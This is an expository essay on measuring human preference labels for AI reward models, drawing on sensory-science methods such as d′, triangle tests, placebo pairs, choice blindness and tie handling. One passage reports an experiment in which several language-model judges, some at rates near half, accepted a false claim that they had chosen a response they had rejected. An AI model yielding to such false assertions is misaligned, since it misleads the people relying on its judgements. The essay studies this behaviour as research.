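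Suppose two weak samples make impressions of 2 and 5 on a scale of strength, and the strong one makes an impression of 6. A judge looking for the strongest sample correctly picks the 6. With the same impressions, a judge looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the 2, because 5 and 6 are close together. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls the first strategy skimming and the second comparison of distances, and describes the second as inferior.

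Each test has its own formula linking d′ to the score. For the strongest of three, the strong sample must beat both weak ones. If its impression is z, the chance that both weak impressions fall below z is Φ(z)², and averaging over all possible values of z gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(z - d′) Φ(z)² dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve. In the triangle test, the judge is right only if the two matching samples seem closer to each other than either does to the odd one. Christensen gives a formula for this as well, and the three formulas produce quite different scores for the same d′:

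| d′ | Stronger of two | Strongest of three | Odd one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 77% | 51% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 78% |

These figures assume that the samples differ in one attribute. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) deals with items, such as colours, that differ in several. The judge still picks the item outside the closest pair, but the probability no longer has a simple formula, so researchers have had to estimate it by slow simulation. Greengard and colleagues cut the time to fit one model of colour vision from 44 minutes to 0.3 seconds. A similar model of text would also need several dimensions, because two responses can differ in tone, length and accuracy at once.

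### Frijters's odour experiment

If this explanation is right, the two tests should give different scores but the same d′. Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, checked this with 18 employees of a Dutch poultry research institute. He dipped paper strips in solutions of linalyl acetate, which smells floral, and laid out three at a time. Each set combined a standard concentration with one of six others, which ranged from about a third to about three times as strong. The employees sniffed each strip once, from left to right. On separate occasions, he asked them to pick the odd strip, the strongest and the weakest.

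The question made a large difference to the scores. Averaged over the six concentrations, the employees were right 47% of the time when they looked for the odd strip and 65% of the time when they looked for the strongest or weakest. Frijters then converted every score to d′, using the formula for the test that had produced it, and fitted a line to the results:

d′ = B × log10(concentration/standard concentration)

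The slope B measures how sensitive the employees were. For finding the odd strip, it was 4.01 in one group of nine and 3.79 in the other. It was 3.36 for finding the strongest strip and 3.77 for the weakest. B averaged 3.90 for finding the odd strip and 3.56 for finding the strongest or weakest, a difference well within sampling error. With either average, d′ reaches 1 when one strip is a little under twice as concentrated as the other.

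Frijters wrote that the results "strongly confirmed" his hypothesis, which is a bit too strong for 18 people. Given the margin of error, the true slopes could differ by about a quarter. The employees also always looked for the odd strip first, so practice could have helped them with the later questions, and the order of sniffing also affected their choices. But d′ did not rise with the 18-point gain in the score. If anything, it was slightly lower when he named the attribute.

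Naming the attribute therefore raises the score without changing sensitivity. Similarly, raters might make more correct choices if a developer replaced "Which response is better?" with "Which response is easier to follow?" The parallel is not exact, because "better" already gives raters a vague direction. The extra correct labels would be useful for training whatever their cause, but they would not show that the raters had become more perceptive, and the gain might disappear if the developer went back to the vague question.

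Frijters also noticed that judges often find all three samples different, even when two of them are identical. He proposed asking judges which two are most similar, since they have to work that out anyway.

### Significant differences and large ones

Many studies report only that judges did better than chance. This shows that people can detect a difference, but gives little indication of its size, because statistical significance also depends on how many judgements the researchers collected.

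In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, Hyma, Saerens and colleagues (2011) fermented the same Chardonnay juice with different yeasts. They compared a wine made with a commercial yeast and one made with a laboratory yeast by giving 65 people six triangle tests each, 390 in all, in which the taster picks the odd glass out of three. The tasters were right 42% of the time, against 33% by chance, and guessers would do this well less than once in a thousand experiments. Tasters also scored 42% when comparing wines from a sake yeast and from ordinary wine yeasts, which suggests a difference of about the same size. But there were only 48 judgements this time, so the probability of such a score by guessing was 8.6%, above the 5% threshold that scientists usually use.

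With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If raters made 1.4 million comparisons, as Meta's did, and chose the response on the left 50.1% of the time, a statistician could be fairly confident that they had a real tendency to favor that side, even though the d′ would be only about 0.004.

How large, then, is the difference behind a score of 42%? One answer applies the same correction for chance as for agreement between raters:

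(0.42 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33) = 0.13

This assumes that 13% of the tasters always find the odd glass and the rest always guess. Christensen says that this assumption is almost always unreasonable, and the individual scores are evidence against it here. If 13% of the 65 tasters had been perfect, about eight of them would have found the odd glass in all six tests. If all the tasters were equally skilled, the expected number would be less than one. Hyma and colleagues found that the scores were consistent with equal skill, although six tests per person are too few to rule out moderate differences.

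A score of 42% in a triangle test, where guessing would get 33%, corresponds to a d′ of about 1, which is roughly the threshold. If the wines differed mainly in one attribute, such as fruitiness, and the researchers had asked the same tasters which of two glasses was fruitier, they should have been right about 76% of the time.

### From agreement to d′

Without an answer key, researchers cannot count a rater's correct choices. But under some strong assumptions, the rate at which two raters agree reveals how often each is right. Suppose two raters are equally able, make independent errors and are each right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

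agreement = p² + (1 - p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement - 1))/2

If the raters agree on 63% of pairs, each is right about 76% of the time, and d′ is about 1. If they agree on 80%, each is right about 89% of the time, and d′ is about 1.7. Leike reported that OpenAI's raters agreed 70–80% of the time, which would imply a d′ of 1.3 to 1.7 if they were choosing between two responses. Even two competent raters would be expected to agree on only about 63% of pairs when the responses are a just noticeable difference apart.

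Food tasters offer a rough check on the formula. In *TasteBench* (2026), 627 untrained people each rated some of the products in a category. The median person ordered pairs of products the same way as the other tasters' average 65% of the time. If we treat that average as the right answer, two such people should agree on 54.5% of pairs, which is 0.09 after correcting for chance. The measured agreement was 0.077 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale. The two statistics are calculated differently, so the close match may be partly luck. The panel's average ranking was much more stable, with a reliability of 0.825 when one half of the panel was compared with the other.

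The formula's assumptions often fail in practice. It assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but their difficulty may vary. If half the pairs are so easy that every rater is right and the other half are so close that everyone guesses, two raters will agree on 75% of the pairs, and each will be right on 75%. The formula implies that each is right on 85%. Mixed difficulty always makes the estimate too high, because easy pairs add more to agreement than to accuracy.

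The raters may also differ in ability. One who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 65% of the time will agree on 63.5% of pairs, the same as two raters who are both right 76% of the time. Averaging raters' results also hides differences in ability. Hosom gives the example of bitterness, which some people are extremely sensitive to and others can barely taste. If a third of a panel has a d′ of 3, a third has 1 and a third has 0, the panel will be right 75% of the time in a choice between two. This corresponds to a d′ of 0.94, which is close to the d′ of only the middle third.

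Shared biases are worse because they make raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose that on 40% of pairs both raters choose the longer response, which is better half the time. On the rest, each rater independently has a 76% chance of being right. They will agree on 78% of pairs. From that agreement rate, the formula implies that each is right 87% of the time, but the true figure is 66%.

Real differences of taste have the opposite effect. Cattelan analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If we count London as the right answer, the students who made a choice were right 67% of the time, and d′ is only about 0.6. But the students who chose Paris did so because they preferred it, not because they couldn't tell it from London.

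ASTM (2020), a technical standards organisation, limits its procedure for calculating d′ to one attribute at a time and assumes that impressions of both items vary equally. Asking which response is better overall may not meet the first condition, because overall quality can involve several attributes. The second condition may also fail, for example if one response is plainly written and the other is a joke that some readers will not get.

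### How much a label tells a developer

The value of a label falls faster than its accuracy does. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If either response is equally likely to be better, a label that is right with probability p carries

information = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

A label carries 1 bit of information if it is always right, about 0.6 bit if it is right 92% of the time, about 0.2 bit at 76%, only 0.007 bit at 55%, and none if it is a coin toss. So about 28 labels that are right 55% of the time, with independent errors, supply as much information as one label at the 76% threshold. At a dollar a comparison, the lower end of Lambert's estimate, a developer would pay $28 for what a more perceptive rater could provide for $1. Asking many people about the same pair and keeping only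 the majority's choice costs even more, because it takes about 50 independent raters who are each right 55% of the time for their majority to be right 76% of the time.

Whether weak labels do harm depends on why they are weak. If two responses are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the developer rewards, so a label that is right 55% of the time wastes only a little money. But a rater may also be right only 55% of the time because one response contains a dangerous error that she has no time to check for. The d′ is the same in both cases, because a small difference in quality and a noisy judgement have the same effect on her choices. In the second case, though, a wrong label trains the model to make the dangerous error more often.

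### Triangle tests on AI output

In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) applied these methods to the output of AI systems that remove background noise from recorded speech. Developers usually compare such systems by average scores on automatic quality measures, but a better score does not mean that anyone can hear the improvement. Jepsen and Jensen ran 45 four-second recordings through four systems, and 92 volunteers took triangle tests online. In each test, a listener heard three versions of a recording, two of them identical and the third either from another system or the original clean speech.

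The listeners found the odd version in 1,775 of 2,541 tests, or 70%, against 33% by chance. Average accuracy ranged from 56% for the hardest pair of systems to 83% for the easiest. It varied even more by recording, from 34%, no better than guessing, to 100%. If every test had been equally hard, 70% would correspond to a d′ of about 2.5. But one number for the whole experiment leaves out this wide variation, and the same is probably true of an average for two language models across thousands of prompts.

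Automatic measures did not reliably predict what people could hear. Differences in scores on PESQ, a widely used measure of speech quality, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listeners' success. The best measure had a correlation of 0.62.

Jepsen and Jensen also asked the listeners which of two versions they would prefer for everyday listening, with "no preference" as an option. Listeners expressed a preference in 68% of trials. For some pairs of systems, they could tell the versions apart but had no clear preference as a group, so people who can detect a difference may still disagree about which version is better. The exact ranking of the pairs is less reliable than the overall result, because the volunteers used their own equipment and surroundings, and different pairs were tested on different recordings.

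Comparable published tests on text seem to be rare, if there are any. One obstacle is that the triangle test doesn't transfer directly. If two of the three responses are identical, a reader can find the odd one by matching words, without noticing its quality. A researcher could instead show readers two different responses from one model and one from another, and ask which came from the other model. This would show whether readers can tell the models apart, though they might do it by a punctuation habit that nobody cares about.

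For training data, it would be more useful to have raters choose between two responses with a planted difference. A researcher could take an accurate 300-word answer, make a copy with one wrong date, and ask raters which version is more accurate. The researcher could then find the threshold for factual mistakes by adding errors, or making them more serious, until raters choose correctly 76% of the time. Reading time would have to vary too. Raters with ten minutes and a search engine should have a lower threshold than raters with one minute, and comparing the two would show how much the extra nine minutes improve raters' accuracy.

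## Preferences reported when there is no difference

A researcher who plants errors in a text to find the point at which raters notice them also needs to know what raters do when there are no errors to notice. Sensory scientists study the equivalent case with a placebo pair, two identical items presented as if they might differ. The name comes from medicine, where doctors credit a drug only with the improvement beyond what patients show after taking a pill with no active ingredient. If people report a preference between two servings of the same product, something other than the product must have caused it, such as the wording of the question, the serving order or chance. The same influences are present when two products really differ, so the placebo pair is the natural control for a preference test.

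### Identical potato chips

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave placebo pairs (two identical samples) to over 2,000 consumers. In the main experiments, people compared two samples of the same potato chips and marked on paper which one they preferred, or that they had no preference. Only about 30% marked "no preference", and listing that option first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference.

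The number of no-preference options mattered much more. When the form offered two or three, the share of people who chose one of them rose to as much as 60%. Adding options to a form doesn't change what people can taste, so many of these preferences depended on the form.

Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans when there was one such option. When there were two, the difference was significant only for Koreans who answered anonymously. There is no sign here that anonymity led to more "no preference" answers, which it should have done if people were inventing preferences to please the researcher.

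*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found that most consumers also reported false preferences when they tested orange juice and cookies as well as chips. Comparing people's separate scores for each sample produced slightly fewer false preferences than asking which sample they preferred. A six-point scale produced the fewest, but only because two scores are more likely to match when there are fewer to choose from.

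Thurstone's model offers a partial explanation. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, use a version with a second number, τ, which is the judge's private standard for "different". She reports no preference when her impressions of the two items differ by less than τ, so

P(no preference) = Φ((τ - d′)/√2) - Φ((-τ - d′)/√2)

For identical items, d′ is 0 and the probability of a "no preference" answer is 2Φ(τ/√2) - 1. If all judges share one standard, τ, it is about 0.54 when 30% of answers are "no preference" and about 1.19 when 60% are. On that assumption, the longer answer sheet more than doubled the standard.

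On this account, someone who prefers one of two identical samples need not be pretending. One mouthful may have seemed saltier, and two chips from the same bag are never exactly alike. But the model does not explain why adding an option should change the standard. Sensory scientists attribute this to hidden demand characteristics, cues about the kind of answer a researcher expects. For example, the question "Which do you prefer?" implies that there is something to prefer.

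Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, used unusual instructions and questions to reverse these cues. Researchers sometimes screen consumers with a placebo pair and keep only those who report no preference. This often leaves just 20–35% of the sample, but 80–90% remained with the new wording. Most people can apparently hold back a false preference if the test makes "no preference" seem like an acceptable answer, although such wording may also discourage people from reporting weak preferences that are real. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, also kept more consumers by using answers about buying instead of liking.

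### Testing a real pair against the placebo baseline

Instead of screening people, researchers can keep everyone and change the baseline. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes a proposal that Daniel and John Ennis made in 2012. For each type of product, researchers would establish an "identicality norm", the proportion of people who report a preference between identical samples, and compare the results for real pairs with it.

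Suppose a company changes its chip recipe and asks 200 people to compare the new chips with the old. Half of them taste the new chips first, so any effect of order should cancel out. If the two recipes were identical, and 30% of people said so, the company would expect the second row of this table:

| | Prefer new | No preference | Prefer old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the real pair | 84 | 40 | 76 |
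| Expected from the placebo baseline | 70 | 60 | 70 |

The usual analysis drops the 40 people with no preference and compares 84 to 76 with an even split. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the company would conclude that nobody cares about the change. A chi-squared test against the placebo baseline uses all three numbers:

χ² = (84 - 70)²/70 + (40 - 60)²/60 + (76 - 70)²/70 = 10.0

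If people had treated the two recipes as identical, a value this large would occur in only about 0.7% of such tests. The value is large mainly because 20 fewer people than expected had no preference. The most likely explanation is that the change matters to some customers, but about as many dislike it as like it. The company could easily miss this because the even split looks like indifference.

The calculation treats the baseline as exact, which Christensen and colleagues show is a mistake unless it comes from a very large sample. If the company had obtained its 70-60-70 baseline from only 200 other people, it would have to allow for chance in both rows. The statistic would then fall to 5.5 and the probability would rise to about 6%, so the result would no longer be significant. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015)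 combines the placebo and real pairs in one model, using the placebo pair to help estimate response bias and the real pair to help estimate the preference beyond it.

Raters would immediately notice that two text responses were identical, so a developer could instead pair a response with a copy that has harmless changes, such as "large" for "big" or two shopping list items swapped. If raters called one version "significantly better" in 10% of these pairs, a similar rate of strong preferences between two models would be weak evidence that the models differ in quality.

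### Swapped choices that raters did not report

Placebo pairs show that people report preferences they have no reason to hold. Choice blindness experiments test whether people recognise the preferences they have already reported. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket to choose between two jams and between two teas. The researchers used jars with a lid at each end and secretly turned them over, so some shoppers were given the option they had rejected when they sampled their choice again and explained it. By the most generous count, the shoppers noticed a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Yet they rated the jams easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10.

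In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to AI training data. Fifty raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset collected by Anthropic. After four of the pairs, Wu showed raters the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 raters objected to none.

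In 42 of the justifications (21%), the rater gave reasons that fitted the swapped response. One rater had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by reference to Venus. After the swap, the rater praised the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Another 69 justifications (34.5%) described the response the rater had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. A further 71 (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either response.

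People can readily explain a choice they never made, so a written reason is weak evidence that a rater had that reason when she chose. This matters to developers who ask for justifications as a check on quality. But the 69 justifications based on the original response show that those raters remembered something about the text they had picked, even though they did not say that the page was wrong.

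These results don't show that the first choice was random. The swap came after that choice, so it tested whether raters remembered or defended it, not how they made it. Wu's raters also agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time. This is below the 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and raters, but random guessing would almost never match the labels that often over 1,000 choices.

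An experiment with faces gives more direct evidence. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore choose the more attractive of two faces, and the participants reported only 17% of the swaps. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately. On swapped pairs, they still rated their original choice higher by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 on pairs where they did not have to explain their choice. The swaps pulled their ratings towards the face they were told they had chosen but did not erase the original preference. Two weeks later, the gap was about 0.55 for both kinds of pair. If the first choices had been random, all of these gaps should have been close to zero.

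The term "choice blindness" may also be misleading, because people can notice a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 64 people in Germany, one with photographs and one with faces. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to point out the affected pairs. Participants identified 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it. Many said they had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

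Grassi and colleagues' evidence for this silent detection, which they call conclusive, is strong for the photographs, where participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps, but much weaker for the faces, where they identified 29%. Text could resemble either. Nine of Wu's raters reported no swaps during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards, so at least some of the 91% was probably reluctance to object. Wu replies that the distinction doesn't matter for training, because a rater who notices an error and stays silent leaves the same record as one who misses it. Wu is right about the record, but the distinction affects the remedy. A developer could fix reluctance by adding a button for reporting mistakes, but that wouldn't help raters who really had forgotten.

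The study has other limits. Fifty people are too few to show which kinds of rater are most susceptible, and professional raters may behave differently from Prolific workers. The justification page showed only one response, while many professional platforms keep both on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. Language models sorted the justifications, although Wu checked the results by hand. Most importantly, ordinary software stores the rater's choice as soon as she makes it, so the 91%, which is the share of swaps that raters let pass in the experiment, does not measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong.

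Wu also tested 15 language models as judges by calmly telling each one that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but the models could see their earlier answers and reasons. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

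### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how much wrong labels matter, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset, reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their labels intact and measured the reward margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

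The smaller model's average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. But accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy dropped to chance only at 50%, when the labels were pure noise.

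The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose response A scores 3 points more than response B, so that raters choose A about 95% of the time. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, A will win

0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 81%

of the comparisons. A gap of only 1.4 points predicts 81%, so the margin has more than halved. A is still ahead, though, and would stay ahead with any share of random reversals below 50%. Accuracy counts only which response is ahead, so it hardly registers the damage.

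Reversing labels changed how the reward model ranked some responses. A smaller margin would do little harm if every gap shrank in proportion, since the rankings would stay the same. But with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed, on 20%. The correlation between length and score also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% corruption. A reward model seems to rely more on length when quality is harder to learn from the labels.

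Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The uncorrupted reward model then scored the picks. As the share of wrong labels rose, the picks' advantage over a random choice shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. However, the corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

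The location of the errors mattered more than their number. In one test, Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, where the responses were hardest to separate. This nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, and the smaller one disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, with 23% disagreement.

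Wu reversed the label on every close pair, which consistently trains a model toward the opposite preference. Raters are most likely to guess on close pairs, but a guess is right about half the time, so unbiased guesses have almost no effect on what the model learns. The test therefore represents raters who share a bias better than raters who guess. One such bias would be a taste for confident wording that leads them to choose the worse response in every close pair.

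Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs also had puzzlingly little effect. A reversed label on a clear pair contradicts the reward model more sharply, so it should lead to a larger correction. Wu's explanation, that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, does not resolve this. Both models were also small by current standards, and an estimated 10–15% of the dataset's labels were already wrong before Wu added more, so the 16% and 33% are best read as rough figures for these two models.

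### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

If raters could declare a tie, they wouldn't have to guess, but each would apply their own standard for what counts as different. A forced choice avoids this. Raters in a hurry could also declare ties to avoid reading the responses, and developers would lose the information in guesses that are right slightly more than half the time.

The argument for allowing ties is that a forced choice turns guesses into labels that look the same as real preferences. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper from the Marketing Science Institute, makes this point about product tests and compares ways of repeating trials to estimate how well people can tell the products apart. *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had to choose among real goods with people who could pay a small cost to defer the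 choice. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently, perhaps partly because they skipped the hardest choices, which would suit a developer who wants clean labels.

Thurstone's model with τ gives an idea of how much information is at stake. Take two responses with a d′ of 0.5, a real difference that is well below the threshold. The first row below is for raters who must choose. The others use the two standards from the potato chip experiments, and the last column gives the average information per pair, counting ties as zero:

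| Rater's options | Ties | Correct when a rater chooses | Information per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | None | 64% | 0.056 bit |
| May declare a tie, τ = 0.54 | 28% | 68% | 0.068 bit |
| May declare a tie, τ = 1.19 | 57% | 73% | 0.068 bit |

Allowing ties yields about a fifth more information from the same amount of reading, because it separates confident choices from weak ones. If the raters in the second row had to choose on the pairs they call ties, they would be right only 53% of the time, so those labels would add very little. Meta's reward model likewise did little better than chance on pairs that raters had marked "negligibly better/unsure". The raters' private standard hardly affects the total information, because stricter raters choose less often but are right more often. These figures assume that raters read just as carefully when they can declare a tie.

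The model also depends on forced guesses being unbiased, which is unlikely. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical stockings tended to pick the pair on the right. If raters who see no difference pick the longer response, training on their labels will produce a preference for length, with no difference in quality to counteract it. This is the strongest reason to allow ties, because more data would not solve the problem.

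Scales of preference strength, like the one Meta used, are a compromise that lets developers keep every choice but give the weak ones less weight. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public dataset of human preferences between texts, trained its reward models with a scaled version of the Bradley-Terry penalty, in which stronger preferences count for more. It cites earlier results in which this worked better than the plain penalty or one with an added margin. The weights still depend on what each rater means by "slightly better", which developers could check by showing raters near-identical pairs.

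### Training on ties

When raters declare ties, developers can drop them, which is simplest, or train on them. For example, they can count a tie as half a vote for each response, which pushes the two scores together. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with training on them in models that learn how simple puzzle games work. The effects were small and inconsistent, and most were within the margin of error. However, a program supplied the preferences and declared a tie only when two predictions were wrong by exactly the same amount, so the experiment did not include anything like a human rater's uncertainty.

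Another way is to change the formula so that it predicts ties. In a standard version, a number k, greater than 1, sets how common they are:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + k × exp(-(rA - rB)))

The probability that B wins has the same formula with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With k at 5, two responses with equal scores each have a 17% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 67%. If A is 3 points ahead, it wins 80% of the time and ties 19% of the time. The reward model therefore has to give two responses similar scores to predict a tie.

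*Reward Lightning* (2026) used a formula of this kind, with k set to 5, to train a reward model for generated video. According to the paper, the ordinary formula often gives tied videos considerably different scores, while the version with ties gives them nearly equal scores and still preserves large differences for clear preferences.

*SoliReward* (2025), also about video, explains why this could matter later in training. A reward model that learns only from wins and losses can give very different scores to two equally good videos. Some good videos may then get extremely high scores for no good reason, and the video generator will learn to produce more like them. Training the reward model on ties between good videos evens out these scores. The same problem could occur with text, for instance if a reward model gave one of two equally good answers a much higher score because it ended with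 a friendly question.

A tie can also hide the fact that each response is better in a different way. In *EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, raters might call two images tied overall when one followed the instructions better and the other looked better. The paper turns each such pair into two training examples with opposite labels, and reports smoother training and more consistent gains. For a reward model with a single score, two opposite labels have the same effect as giving each image half a vote, since both methods push the images' scores together. The model would need a separate score for each quality to record which image was better at what.

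## Comparing two responses and scoring one

When a developer asks for scores, a rater who sees no difference between two responses can give both a 5 out of 7 rather than guess or declare a tie. Developers have mostly chosen comparisons, partly because they think comparing two responses is easier than scoring one. This claim is narrower than the claim that judging is easier than writing, and several experiments have tested it directly.

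### Why comparing might be easier

Psychology experiments have found a limit on how well people identify things one at a time. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the American psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people learned a number for each of several tones and then had to identify single tones by number. They rarely confused two or three tones but made many mistakes with larger sets. However many tones the experimenters added, the answers carried only about 2.5 bits of information, which is equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly (2^2.5 is about 6). For saltiness, the limit was about four levels. But people can tell hundreds of tones apart when they hear two in a row.

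The psychologist Donald Laming went further and argued that no judgement is absolute. Holmes, Black and Morin summarise his view in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report for the English exams regulator Ofqual: someone who judges a single item still compares it with a standard in her head. On this account, a rater who scores one response compares it with her idea of a 5. Comparing two responses should be easier because both are in front of her.

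A choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit, so even within Miller's limit, a score that carried 2.5 bits would give more information than two perfect comparisons. Scores for text are probably much noisier than that, but they could still be useful.

Comparisons also remove differences in leniency. Suppose two raters score the same two responses out of 10:

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
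|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 7 |
| Response B | 3 | 6 |

Both raters think A is better. But if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B wins by 6 to 4. One can write each score as

score = quality + rater's leniency + noise

A rater's leniency affects her impressions of both responses, so it cancels out when she compares them, but when a different rater scores each response, differences in leniency add noise. If two responses have a d′ of 1, a rater who compares them is right 76% of the time. If two separate raters score them instead, and leniency varies between raters as much as one rater's impressions vary from moment to moment, the better response gets the higher score only 69% of the time.

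A developer can remove leniency from scores too. If the raters score a similar mix of responses, the developer can subtract each rater's average from her scores. In the example, the strict rater's average is 3.5 and the lenient rater's is 6.5, and both scored A half a point above their own average.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. The rater has to read two texts for each judgement, and her choice shows only which one she ranked higher, even if both are bad. If two answers recommend the same dangerous dose of a drug, a rater may pick the one with the clearer layout, and the record will look just like a choice between two excellent answers. Meta's scale of preference strength doesn't solve this, because it records only how much better one response is than the other.

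### Scoring and comparing the same responses

In the most direct test, the same people compared responses and scored them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs of responses from a public dataset collected by Anthropic and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Each person scored 80 responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in 40 pairs, with ties allowed. Two people judged each item.

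To compare the two tasks, Dsouza and Kovatchev converted scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring response as the winner. Two people agreed on 54% of pairs when their preferences came from scores and on 59% when they compared the responses directly. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.38 for scoring and 0.40 for comparing, practically no difference. People who compared directly favored opposite responses more often, on 19% of pairs against 14%, but they agreed more often overall because fewer of their disagreements involved a tie.

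Dsouza and Kovatchev also report chance-corrected agreement of 0.48 on the scores and 0.43 on the direction and strength of preferences. The two figures measure different things, so the higher one doesn't necessarily favour scoring. A difficult prompt may lead to two poor responses, and raters who notice this will agree on low scores even if they disagree about which response is worse.

The study is decent evidence that raters do not agree much more when comparing two responses than when scoring one. It does not show how often either kind of judgement was right or how long each task took. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word meant.

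The format affected the answers. The same person's scores and comparisons gave the same verdict for only 60% of pairs, although they gave opposite verdicts for only 12%. The pairs people disagreed about most in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed about most in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, but with only two people judging each item, chance alone would change much of which pairs they disagreed about.

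In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 and human comparisons for 500 pairs of responses. The scores and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. They called this an inconsistency problem affecting about 60% of the data, but most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

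Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the disagreement between scores and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side had called a tie. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person.

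Their second finding is harder to explain away. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the improvement was 11 percentage points with the comparison-trained reward model and 5 with the score-trained one. When people scored the same responses, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. Training on comparisons could therefore look much better or no better than training on scores, depending on whether the final test used comparisons or scores.

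Asking raters for more than one choice at a time seems to make the task harder. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained raters pick the best of five summaries for 500 documents. For another 500, the raters ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished, using a new screen that let them highlight words. Chance-corrected agreement on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46, and the task took longer. The new screen may partly explain these results, because the raters had used the old one for six months, and agreement had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 documents. The raters did not give scores, so the study is better evidence about the added difficulty of ranking than about the difference between comparing and scoring.

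Other studies do favour comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which people's comparisons produced more robust rankings of texts than their direct ratings. In one, comparisons by trained online workers measured qualities such as the negativity of campaign advertisements more reliably than experts' ratings did.

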